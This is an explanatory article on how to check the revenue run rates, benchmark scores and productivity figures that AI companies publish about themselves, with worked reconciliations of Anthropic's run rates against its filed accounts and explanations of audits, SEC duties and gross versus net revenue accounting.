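# Checking the revenue, capability and return figures that AI companies publish about themselves

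## What do AI companies report about themselves, and what does checking it involve?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, regularly publish figures on their sales, their models' abilities and the work those models save. The company that publishes a figure usually also collected the data and chose the measure. Investors use these figures to value companies, customers use them to choose between products, and regulators and forecasters use them to judge how fast the technology is advancing.

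### Three kinds of claim

On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. Mills attributed the figure to unnamed sources and gave no definition for it. Nine days later, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) put the figure at $50 billion.

The two numbers differ because of the accounting method, not because sales were lost. Both are run rates, meaning sales from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. The higher one was an attempt to match the method of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of Claude. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, explained the difference to Axios using a $100 sale through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own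 share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with GAAP, the US rules for company accounts.

OpenAI holds the sales records behind both numbers. It chose the method for calculating the lower one, while the higher one came about because investors wanted a like-for-like comparison. OpenAI has a lot to gain from a high figure. It was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

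AI companies mostly report their models' abilities as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Anthropic published a table of these scores when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. R&D World (2026) compiled a similar table from the companies' own documents, in which Mythos 5 scores 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 83.4. In Terminal-Bench, a model does tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Outside researchers wrote the tasks and the scoring rule, but Anthropic ran the test on its own models, kept the records and decided which benchmarks to show. Anthropic also sells access to the models, and high scores help it do so.

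The productivity example comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reported 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour by the company's research staff. An agent is a model that does coding or research tasks with some independence. OpenAI added up the time its agents spent running, regardless of what they produced, and divided by an eight-hour day. A ratio of 3.1 therefore means 24.8 hours of running time per human workday, and a single agent running day and night would score 3.0 by itself.

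OpenAI holds the logs and devised the ratio. Its incentive to report a high value is more mixed than its incentive to report high revenue. In the same post, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which impresses investors and recruits, but it also argued that governments should require companies to track this kind of progress publicly. Claims about the money or time that customers save are similar, except that the customer holds part of the data.

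### Who acts on the numbers

Investors reacted to the lower OpenAI figure within hours, according to the headline of Wheatley (2026), *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, a report by 鲍 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, listed the losses on 8 October: the Nasdaq index closed down 1.4%, Oracle lost more than 5.5%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, lost more than 7%. It also cited the Financial Times' view that the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important single measure of world demand for AI.

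The other users risk less money from day to day, but they also rely on the figures. A business choosing a coding model may start from a launch table because running its own trial takes weeks. A regulator who wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI research has little evidence beyond the companies' own measurements. Forecasters may use the same measurements in models of future progress, where misreading 3.1 as "three times the research" would carry an error into every later step.

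### False, misleading and untestable figures

People who distrust a company's number may mean different things. One is that the figure is false by its own definition, as when the ledger shows $45 billion and the company prints $50 billion. Outsiders can sometimes check for this by comparing one figure with another. According to 鲍, OpenAI's investor document put annualised revenue at about $30 billion at the end of July and close to $50 billion at the end of September. If the rate for August was $40 billion, three months at those rates come to $10 billion, which is the third-quarter revenue that OpenAI gave investors, as The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported. The higher series, from $40 billion to $70 billion, would have produced nearly $14 billion. The lower figures are therefore consistent with the quarterly revenue, but this doesn't prove they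 are true, since all of these figures came from OpenAI and reached the press through unnamed people.

A true figure can still mislead. In early December 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that advertising in ChatGPT had reached a run rate of $3 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) pointed out that this followed a spike on Cyber Monday, one of the heaviest shopping days of the year, and that the rate before the holidays was $2 billion. Friar's figure may be accurate, but one unusual period is not enough to predict $3 billion of advertising sales over the next twelve months. The $70 billion figure had a similar fault, because it circulated without the method that produced it.

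Outsiders cannot test some of the figures that AI companies publish, though the figures may be accurate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described several independent organisations that tried to evaluate Fable 5 but could not do so fully. The model refused some test prompts or passed them to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, it passed every prompt to Opus 4.8. The testers could not confirm Anthropic's scores, though they had no evidence that the scores were wrong.

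Any of these faults can occur without an intent to deceive, and each has a different remedy. Recalculating a figure can show that it is false. A misleading figure needs a definition and some context beside it, and an untestable one can be checked only if the company grants access.

### Five things to establish

Checking a figure means finding out how the company defined it, what data it used, how it measured, which results it left out, and whether the published statement matches the result. The claim that Mythos 5 scores 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 against GPT-5.5's 83.4 illustrates how much an outsider can check.

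The definition has to specify the model as well as the test. Anthropic offers the same model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, under two names. Fable 5 is the public version, with safety classifiers that watch for risky requests. If a classifier is triggered during a task, Opus 4.8 takes over. R&D World's table gives Fable 5 a score of 84.3, so the 88.0 belongs to a version that the general public could not use. The documents supply the definition in this case, but often they do not. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion. Willison (2026), who singled out that line, got the formula from a Reuters column citing "a person familiar with the matter".

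The data behind a benchmark score include the tasks, the record of each attempt, and everything the model was trained on. If the training material included test questions or answers, a problem known as contamination, the score reflects memory as well as skill. Outsiders can look for signs of contamination in a model's answers, but only Anthropic can search its training data, so they largely have to take the company's word about contamination.

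A model's score depends on its elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts used to draw performance from it. GPT-5.5 got its 83.4 with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own command-line tool. The gap of 4.6 points is therefore between two packages of model and software, and the model may account for only part of it. OpenAI reported that two API settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, another benchmark. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories.

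Omissions are the hardest thing for outsiders to detect. A company can leave out failed runs, awkward tasks or whole benchmarks, sometimes for good reasons. How it scores interrupted runs also affects the result. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5's score includes work that Opus 4.8 did after taking over interrupted runs. The software company Vellum noted that on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 got a zero wherever its safeguards intervened. Fable 5 scored 17.1% on that benchmark, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 31.4%. Some of that increase may reflect fewer interventions rather than greater skill.

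OpenAI's productivity post similarly excludes uncertain outcomes from its published success rates, which are based on an automated classifier's judgments of whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks. If 50 of 100 tasks succeeded, 20 failed and 30 were uncertain, the published rate would be 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Companies may also leave out whole categories of financial figures. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, written before Anthropic publicly filed to sell shares, found that the company had published run rates but no quarterly revenue, profit margin or net income.

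The last check is whether the published statement matches the numbers. They support "Mythos 5 scored higher than GPT-5.5, each with its own software", but not "Anthropic's public model is well ahead", because Fable 5 led by 0.9 points. Overstatements like this often appear after a company has published its figure. OpenAI reported effort in agent-workdays and warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as its metrics. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026, Fortune) described the ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) repeated the figure and noted that it could easily sound like extra researchers.

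### The vocabulary of auditing

In accounting, an audit is an independent examination of a claim against agreed criteria, ending in a signed opinion. The auditor gathers evidence directly, for example by matching recorded sales to contracts and bank receipts. Auditors usually test a sample, so their opinion offers high confidence but not certainty. A review is less thorough. The reviewer questions managers, looks for figures that seem out of line, and reports whether anything suggested a serious error. Accountants call the lower level of confidence this provides "limited assurance".

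An auditor judges a claim against a set of rules, called criteria, and without them can confirm little more than the arithmetic. GAAP provides criteria for recognised revenue, which is the revenue a company enters in its accounts for a stated period. GAAP does not define a run rate, so two companies can annualise revenue from different periods and both call the result a run rate. Benchmarks have scoring rules, but these may not specify which tools a model can use or how to count an interrupted run.

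Materiality is the size at which an error begins to matter to someone making a decision, so it depends on how the figure is used. An error of $100 million in annual revenue of $50 billion is 0.2%, and few investors would change their minds over it. One point on Terminal-Bench would hardly matter if two models stood 20 points apart, but it is enough to reverse the order of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

A checker is independent if it has no stake in the answer and the company cannot punish it for an unwelcome one. An OpenAI classifier that grades OpenAI's agents may be accurate, but it is not independent. A regulator's involvement does not by itself mean that a company's figures have been independently checked. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its share offering, states that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed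 upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The commission enforces disclosure rules, while an outside auditor examines the accounts.

### Why silence is hard to read

According to an economic argument called unravelling, buyers could manage without any of this by assuming the worst of a company that keeps quiet. For example, suppose three sellers have products worth 90, 70 and 50, and each can prove its product's value at no cost. The best seller discloses. Buyers then value the two silent products at 60 on average, so the seller with 70 discloses as well. Only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers can infer that its product is worth 50.

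The argument for treating silence as bad news assumes that buyers know the seller has the figure, and that disclosure is easy and believable. Those assumptions often fail for frontier AI companies. A company may never have run the test, or it may be protecting a trade secret or a security measure, both of which OpenAI names as limits on what it will publish about its research. As a private company, OpenAI also has no duty to publish regular accounts. Buyers who treat every silence as bad news will wrongly mark down many sound companies, but those who don't will give weak ones the benefit of the doubt. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), OpenAI's total run rate had not grown in two months and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. An investor who heard only Friar's $3 billion advertising figure,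 which came out at about the same time, would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

Honest companies also lose when investors can't verify reported figures. Suppose two companies each announce $50 billion in revenue, but one of them really earned $40 billion. Investors who know that one is exaggerating, but not which, will value both as if they had about $45 billion in revenue. The honest company would gain from a check that investors trusted, provided the check cost less than the discount it removed. But an examination takes staff time and may expose terms agreed with partners, and a fixed definition stops a company from switching to a more flattering one next quarter.

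Part of the harm also falls on companies that didn't publish the figures. Oracle and CoreWeave had no part in producing either OpenAI figure, but their shareholders lost money when the second replaced the first. OpenAI doesn't have to account for those losses when it decides how carefully to define a number, so it probably has less to gain from clarity than the market as a whole does.

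## What does a run-rate revenue figure measure, and has it held up?

A run rate measures the current pace of sales. Fast-growing companies favour the measure because their annual accounts go out of date quickly. Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investor research site Sacra, but its run rate at the end of the year was about $9 billion. Both figures can be right, because the annual total includes the early months of 2025, when Anthropic was selling far less than in December.

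### The formulas

Anthropic charges for Claude in two ways. Many business customers pay for the amount they use, while subscribers pay a fixed price each month. The formula that Willison quoted from Karen Kwok, a columnist for Reuters Breakingviews, handles the two separately:

run rate = 13 × (usage sales in the last 28 days) + 12 × (subscription sales in one month)

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, which is close enough to a year, and each period contains exactly four of each weekday. Calendar months are less even. February is about a tenth shorter than March, and some months have an extra weekend, when offices use less software.

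Anthropic later described the same method in its registration statement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) describes it as annualising usage charges from a rolling 28-day window and subscription charges from one month. Usage charges matter more, since they brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra.

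OpenAI's method is harder to establish. Ed Zitron, whose newsletter is highly critical of AI companies' finances, wrote in *The Beginning Of History* that the $25 billion run rate the press was reporting for OpenAI in early March 2026 was four weeks of revenue multiplied by 12. A year has thirteen four-week periods, so that method would give a figure about 8% too low. Multiplying by 13 would give $27.1 billion. Kwok warned in May, in *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, that definitions of run-rate revenue "can be slippery".

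### How one large customer can inflate the result

Suppose a company sells $100 million of usage every 28 days and $20 million of subscriptions every month. Its run rate is 13 × 100 + 12 × 20, or $1,540 million. One customer then spends an extra $30 million on a one-time project to rewrite its old software, and finishes within the 28 days. Usage sales for that period rise to $130 million, and the run rate becomes 13 × 130 + 12 × 20, or $1,930 million.

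The company has earned $30 million more, but its run rate has gone up by $390 million, or 25%. If sales then return to normal, the company will bring in about $1,570 million in the year that includes the project. The run rate will fall back to $1,540 million once the project drops out of the window.

Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. In late May, Willison cited an Axios note in which an anonymous consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Willison multiplied this by 12 to get an extra $6 billion of run rate. Under the usage part of Anthropic's formula, the extra could be as much as $6.5 billion, about 14% of the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic announced that month. The story comes from one unnamed person, and the expensive month may not have fallen inside the window that Anthropic used. But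 Anthropic does depend on a few very large buyers. Its five biggest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

A rolling window also produces a new run rate every day, and the company chooses which day's figure to announce. The choice makes little difference while sales are rising every week, because a later figure would be higher still. It matters more when sales have levelled off but still fluctuate, because the company can announce only the figure from its best four weeks.

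Annualising also means assuming that every recent sale will be repeated. Nolan reported Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. If the share was the same in October, such customers accounted for $4 billion to $6 billion of the $81 billion run rate, and Anthropic might cut them off. Price cuts can also make past sales a poor guide to future revenue. Sacra cites Anthropic's estimate that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

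Customer counts can also be based on annualized spending. When it announced a funding round in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that more than 500 customers were spending over $1 million "on an annualized basis". If Anthropic used its usual formula, a customer that had spent $80,000 in its first 28 days would qualify, because 13 × $80,000 is $1.04 million. The stricter count in the registration statement includes only customers that brought in at least $1 million over the previous twelve months. According to EconoTimes, more than 1,900 had done so by the end of September.

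### Anthropic's run rates in 2026

Anthropic's run rate rose ninefold in ten months.

| Date | Run rate | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Anthropic |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic |
| End of February | $19 billion | Unnamed people |
| 6 April | over $30 billion | Anthropic |
| May | over $47 billion | Anthropic |
| End of July | over $65 billion | An unnamed person |
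| 31 October | about $81 billion | Anthropic, in its registration statement |

Willison collected the figures for December, February, April and May from Anthropic's own announcements. The $19 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), published on 3 March, which cited anonymous sources. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn* took the July figure from Reuters, which cited a person familiar with the company's finances.

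When Anthropic's run-rate revenue passed $30 billion, Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) found no company in any era that had grown as fast at that size without acquisitions. Peers, in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, was less impressed by how the figure reached the public. He wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to list their shares soon so that investors would get "proper financial disclosure".

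### Comparing the run rates with the accounts

Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on 26 October, and its run-rate figures can be checked against the accounts in it. Sacra reports recognised revenue of $4,731 million for the first quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $11,555 million for the second quarter and $16,956 million for the third.

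A run rate is a yearly pace, so a quarter's average run rate divided by four should be close to that quarter's revenue. The run rate is public for only seven dates. The simplest way to estimate it for the days in between is to draw a straight line from each figure to the next.

For the first quarter, the steps are:

- From 31 December to 12 February, the run rate climbs from $9 billion to $14 billion. That is 43 days at an average of $11.5 billion.
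- From 12 February to 28 February, it climbs from $14 billion to $19 billion, which is 16 days at an average of $16.5 billion.
- The line from $19 billion on 28 February to $30 billion on 6 April passes through $28.2 billion on 31 March. That gives 31 days at an average of $23.6 billion.

The average for the quarter, weighted by days, is (43 × 11.5 + 16 × 16.5 + 31 × 23.6) ÷ 90, or $16.6 billion. Dividing that by four gives $4.1 billion.

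The second quarter requires a guess. On 28 May, Anthropic announced that it had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month" but gave no date. With the crossing placed on 15 May, the same method gives these results, in billions of dollars:

| Quarter of 2026 | Average run rate | Average divided by four | Revenue in the accounts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 | −12% |
| Second | 44.9 | 11.2 | 11.6 | −3% |
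| Third | 67.3 | 16.8 | 17.0 | −1% |

The run rates imply revenue of $32.2 billion over the nine months, slightly less than the $33.2 billion in the accounts, so on this test Anthropic did not exaggerate.

But the test favours Anthropic, because a run rate describes the weeks before its date. The $30 billion figure for 6 April covers sales since about 9 March, so it represents the pace in late March. When growth is fast, sales on the day of an announcement are well above the average for the window. Moving every figure back 14 days, to the middle of its window, corrects for this and raises the estimates to $4.9 billion, $12.3 billion and $17.5 billion, which are 5%, 7% and 3% above the accounts.

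The run rates therefore agree with the accounts to within several per cent, but it isn't clear whether they were slightly high or low. Uncertainty about the date in May could by itself move the second-quarter estimate by about $0.4 billion in either direction. If the run rates were high, credits and refunds, which accountants deduct from revenue, might explain part of the excess, but the published figures don't confirm this.

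The run rates did much worse as forecasts. As a prediction for 2026, the $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025 was far too low, since Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first six months alone. It was too low because sales kept growing, and would have been too high if they had shrunk.

### The dispute over the $5 billion

In March 2026 none of these accounts were public, and two of Anthropic's numbers seemed to contradict each other. On 3 March, Bloomberg reported the run rate of $19 billion. Six days later, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in a sworn declaration that the company had earned revenue "exceeding $5 billion to date" since it began selling its products. Anthropic was suing the US government, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Department of War, and Rao's declaration described the harm the label was doing. The Times of India's *Anthropic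 takes US government to court* reproduced much of it.

Zitron argued the next day that the numbers could not both be right. He took the run rates that had appeared since January 2025, divided each by 12 to get a month's revenue, and estimated revenue for some of the periods in between. The total came to $6.66 billion, a third more than Rao's figure. Zitron wrote that he was not accusing Anthropic of lying, but called annualised revenue "a deliberate attempt to obfuscate things". He also rejected earlier press reports that the company had made $4.5 billion in 2025.

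flyingpenguin's *Where’s Ed* (2026), a blog post supporting Zitron, set out the ten run rates behind the sum and concluded that they overstated the business by 25% to 35%. The post also argued that Rao wanted to impress the court with Anthropic's size and so would have given the biggest number he could.

The argument about Rao's motive is weak, because a modest revenue figure suited his point. He contrasted Anthropic's revenue with the more than $60 billion it had raised from investors to argue that the company could not survive without outside capital, and that the government's action might deter investors from providing it.

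Commenters in a forum thread started by latinodev quoted a simpler explanation that Kwok reported in Breakingviews. According to a person familiar with the matter, the $5 billion was GAAP revenue from 2023 to the end of December 2025. Rao's total therefore left out the first ten weeks of 2026, when Anthropic was growing fastest, while Zitron's sum included most of them.

Readers in March had to take that explanation on trust, but annual figures published later support it. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025. The total is $5,012 million, so Rao's "exceeding $5 billion" was correct for that period. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, also reported that revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, which fits the annual figures.

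Zitron was also wrong about 2025. He calculated that the published run rates implied revenue of $3.64 billion for the year, almost $1 billion less than the accounts report. Much of the shortfall comes from a gap in his list. The ten run rates in flyingpenguin's table, each divided by 12, add up to $5.45 billion, and Zitron's four estimates for missing periods add $1.21 billion, for his total of $6.66 billion. None of these fourteen entries covers 21 August to 30 September 2025. Anthropic's run rate was about $6 billion then, so the list leaves out roughly $0.7 billion of revenue for those 41 days. Drawing straight lines between the same run rates, with no days left out, gives about $4.3 billion for 2025, or 5% less than the accounts.

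Still, Zitron had good reason to ask the question. Rao signed the declaration on or shortly before 9 March, and most readers would take "to date" to mean up to that day. By then, Anthropic's total revenue was probably between $7.6 billion and $8 billion, judging by the run rates and the first-quarter accounts. Rao's figure was about a third lower. The declaration gave no end date for that figure, and adding "as of 31 December 2025" would have prevented most of the argument.

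The dispute continued in May, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter and expected $10.9 billion in the second. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, Zitron (2026) replied that this would mean Anthropic had made over 90% of its lifetime revenue in a single quarter. He was again assuming that the $5 billion covered revenue up to March. With the December cut-off, the first quarter was 49% of all the revenue Anthropic had earned by the end of March. Zitron also added up the run rates for the quarter and got $5.25 billion, 11% above the figure in the accounts. His total was too high partly because he used the 12 February run rate for all of January.

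The leaked quarterly figures were quite accurate. Fortune (2026) reported in August, based on company documents, that Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was $4.73 billion, which matches the later filing. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, above the $10.9 billion the company had told investors to expect.

Willison argued in May that the run rates were probably honest. Anthropic published them while raising money, so inventing them would have been securities fraud, and the real numbers would come out when the company filed to sell shares. The accounts have so far proved him right. His argument is weaker for a company that can delay publishing its accounts.

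### What the comparison cannot detect

Both the run rates and the accounts come from Anthropic's own sales records. If the company had recorded a sale that never took place, both figures would have been higher, and they would still agree. The comparison is good evidence that Anthropic applied its formula consistently to the sales it later reported, but little evidence that those sales were real.

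An audit could look into that, but Rijo pointed out that the 2026 quarterly accounts are unaudited. The run rate has had even less outside scrutiny. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic described the figure in its filing as based on internal data that outside parties have not independently verified. Anthropic also cautioned that the run rate is neither GAAP revenue nor a forecast. Some of the evidence an auditor would need exists outside the company. According to Nolan, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which presumably keep their own records of the sales.

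The test also cannot detect small errors. If the true figure for May had been 10% lower than the $47 billion Anthropic announced, the second-quarter estimate would have changed by only about 6%. Moving the dates back by two weeks changes the estimate by more than that. The series could therefore include a one-off month of customer spending of the size the consultant described without the test detecting it.

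### Companies without filed accounts

Other startups have published false revenue figures. Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development and had Microsoft as an investor, told its lenders that its 2024 sales were about $220 million. It later cut the figure to about $55 million, and it entered insolvency proceedings in 2025. A disagreement over 28-day windows or partners' shares would not produce a fourfold gap in a full year's sales. Comparing the company's monthly and annual figures might not have exposed the problem if both came from the same faulty records, so someone had to check the individual sales.

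There is no sign of this in OpenAI's figures, but the company has published no accounts, so outsiders can only compare one informal number with another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, put first-quarter sales at $5.7 billion, according to Kwok. That is a yearly pace of $22.8 billion, which is plausible beside a run rate of $25 billion in early March because sales were growing.

The summer figures fit less well. In mid-August, Fortune repeated a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's run rate was over $40 billion, and warned that OpenAI might not calculate it the same way as Anthropic. OpenAI's own investor document, which the press described in October, put the rate at about $30 billion at the end of July. Growth in early August could explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from how sales through partners were counted. Investors had no filed revenue figure to check, and may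 not get one until OpenAI sells shares to the public. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in late October that the sale was now expected in 2027.

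## What do audited accounts settle, and what do they leave open?

Even for Anthropic, which has filed accounts, auditors have examined at most 13% of all the revenue it has reported. Its annual accounts for 2023 to 2025 show $5.0 billion of revenue, while its unaudited accounts for the first nine months of 2026 show $33.2 billion.

### How an auditor tests revenue

Suppose a bank signs a contract on 1 December to buy $12 million of Claude usage over a year, and pays in advance. The auditor reads the contract to find out what Anthropic promised, at what price, and whether the bank can cancel. The auditor then compares the invoice with the contract and with the records of what the bank used. If the bank uses the same amount each month, only $1 million counts as revenue for the year ending 31 December, even though Anthropic already has the other $11 million.

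The auditor also traces the payment to a bank statement, preferably sent straight from Anthropic's bank. If a customer hasn't paid yet, the auditor can write to ask how much it owes, with the reply going directly to the auditor. A forged contract might pass the first check, but the forger would also need real cash or a customer willing to lie.

Auditors test timing separately, with a cut-off test, because a company can raise one year's revenue by recording some of the next year's sales early. They check sales on both sides of the year end and look for January refunds that cancel December sales. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was selling at a rate of about $9 billion a year, or $173 million a week. Recording the first week of January's sales in December would have raised its 2025 revenue by nearly 4%.

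AI usage produces too many small charges to check by hand, so the auditor also has to test the billing system. Internal controls are the procedures that prevent or catch errors in that system. They might limit who can change a price or edit a usage log, or compare each day's usage with the amount billed. An invoice that matches the usage logs is weak evidence if an employee could have altered the logs unnoticed. Good controls let the auditor rely on a smaller sample of sales.

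An audit can establish that customers owed the money and paid it, but not that they will spend it again. A month of accidental heavy spending still counts as a valid sale if the customer has to pay, and so does a sale to a customer that Anthropic later bans. Auditors also miss some frauds, which critics blame partly on companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

### What a US listing adds

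A private company can have its accounts audited without publishing them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter article that compares companies' filings, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public only because Zitron obtained the figures and the Financial Times verified them. The accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

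A company that sells shares to the public must include audited annual accounts in its registration statement. Investors who buy the shares can sue over a material error in that document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care. The auditor is liable only for the accounts it audited, not for Anthropic's run rate, customer counts or 2026 quarterly figures.

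A listed company normally files audited accounts every year and unaudited accounts for the quarters in between, which its auditor reviews. The chief executive and finance chief certify that, as far as they know, each report contains no material untruth and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Managers must also assess the company's internal controls each year, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on them. Newly listed companies are exempt from both requirements until their second annual report.

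Adjusted profit is profit with certain costs left out. SEC rules require a company that publishes it to show the closest GAAP figure at least as prominently and to list the steps from one to the other. The company also can't leave out the normal cash costs of running the business if that makes the figure misleading. Under looser guidance for run rates, customer counts and similar metrics, companies should define each metric, explain how they calculate it and disclose changes in the method, but the auditor gives no opinion on the result.

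| Duty | Anthropic | SpaceX, owner of xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish audited annual accounts | Yes, starting with its registration statement | Yes, starting with its registration statement | No |
| File quarterly accounts that an auditor has reviewed | From 2027 | Since its June 2026 listing | No |
| Have officers certify each report | From the annual report for 2026 | Since its June 2026 listing | No |
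| Have the auditor report on internal controls | From the second annual report | From the second annual report | No |
| Avoid fraud when selling shares | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nolan reported that Anthropic aimed to list in late November, during Thanksgiving week. Its registration statement already includes the third quarter, so the first report its officers have to certify is the annual report for 2026, in early 2027. That report should also identify "critical audit matters", the parts of the accounts that the auditor found hardest to test. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that a registration statement doesn't include these. Smaller companies can claim exemptions as "emerging growth" companies, but Anthropic left that box empty on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

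SpaceX has the same duties, but its accounts cover rockets and satellites as well as xAI. An error that would be serious for xAI alone may be too small to matter for the group. OpenAI had also filed a draft by June, according to Parekh. The public can't read a confidential draft, and filing one doesn't start regular reporting.

### Gross and net revenue

Going public would not by itself make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's. If a cloud provider keeps $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic's gross method gives $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while the net method gives $80 of revenue. The seller has $80 left either way, so its profit is the same. But if that profit is $10, the profit margin is 10% under the gross method and 12.5% under the net method. An investor who values the company at 20 times revenue would also value it 25% higher under the gross method.

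GAAP bases the choice on control. A seller that controls the service before the customer receives it is the principal and records the full price, while a seller that only arranges someone else's sale is an agent and records its commission. Accountants consider who is responsible for delivering the service, who sets the price and who bears the risk of unsold stock. Sales through cloud providers can be hard to classify, because Anthropic builds the model but the cloud provider may host it and bill the customer. McKenna says in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

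*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirmed that Anthropic's filing uses the gross method for marketplace sales. An auditor can check that the method fits the contracts and that Anthropic applies it consistently, but can't make OpenAI use the same method.

Estimates of how much gross accounting adds to Anthropic's revenue differ widely. OpenAI reportedly put the effect at about $8 billion when Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion, or 27% of the total. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net accounting would reduce revenue by 6% to 10%.

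The filing lets readers infer the cloud providers' fees from each estimate. Nolan reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through their marketplaces, and *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) puts the share at more than 40%. Dividing each estimate by the marketplace share gives the average fee. These fees are inferred because Anthropic has not published the actual ones.

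| Estimate | Reduction in total revenue | Implied fee if 40% of revenue passes through marketplaces | Implied fee if 50% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported claim | 27% | 67% | 53% |
| Axios' source, high end | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Axios' source, low end | 6% | 15% | 12% |

For OpenAI's estimate to be right, cloud providers would have to keep more than half of every marketplace sale. That would be a high fee for finding and billing customers, though less surprising if it also covered running the model. Marketplaces may have accounted for a larger share of sales in April, when the run rate passed $30 billion, than over the full nine months. But even if every sale had gone through a marketplace, the estimate would still require an average fee of 27%.

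Anthropic's costs provide another test. Its revenue of $16.3 billion and operating loss of $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026 imply operating costs of $17.0 billion. Computing costs were about $8.9 billion, judging by their share of second-quarter revenue and their growth since the first quarter. Another $2.3 billion went on share-based pay and donations of shares. That leaves $5.7 billion for everything else, including the cloud providers' fees if Anthropic doesn't count them as computing costs.

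Fees of 27% of revenue would come to $4.3 billion, leaving Anthropic only $1.4 billion for cash salaries, marketing, lawyers and offices. That is possible but tight for a company that had 5,300 employees by September. Fees of 6% to 10% would come to between $1.0 billion and $1.6 billion, leaving much more for these expenses. The lower estimate is more plausible, even though it comes from an unnamed person who may want Anthropic to look good. OpenAI, as a rival, had the opposite incentive. It may also have assumed that Anthropic's partners charge what its own do, since the gap between OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion run rates is 29% of the higher figure.

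The method doesn't change which company is larger. Axios compared a run rate of $65 billion for Anthropic with $40 billion for OpenAI, and found that Anthropic would still be $19 billion to $21 billion ahead after the adjustment. OpenAI's own lower figure for the end of July would widen the lead to about $30 billion.

The method does affect other figures that investors use, such as Anthropic's "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by the cost of computing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported a ratio of 2.08 for the second quarter. The ratio would be about 1.9 if net revenue were 10% lower than gross revenue, and 1.5 on OpenAI's estimate. Even under the gross method, it fell to about 1.7 by the third quarter because computing costs grew faster than sales.

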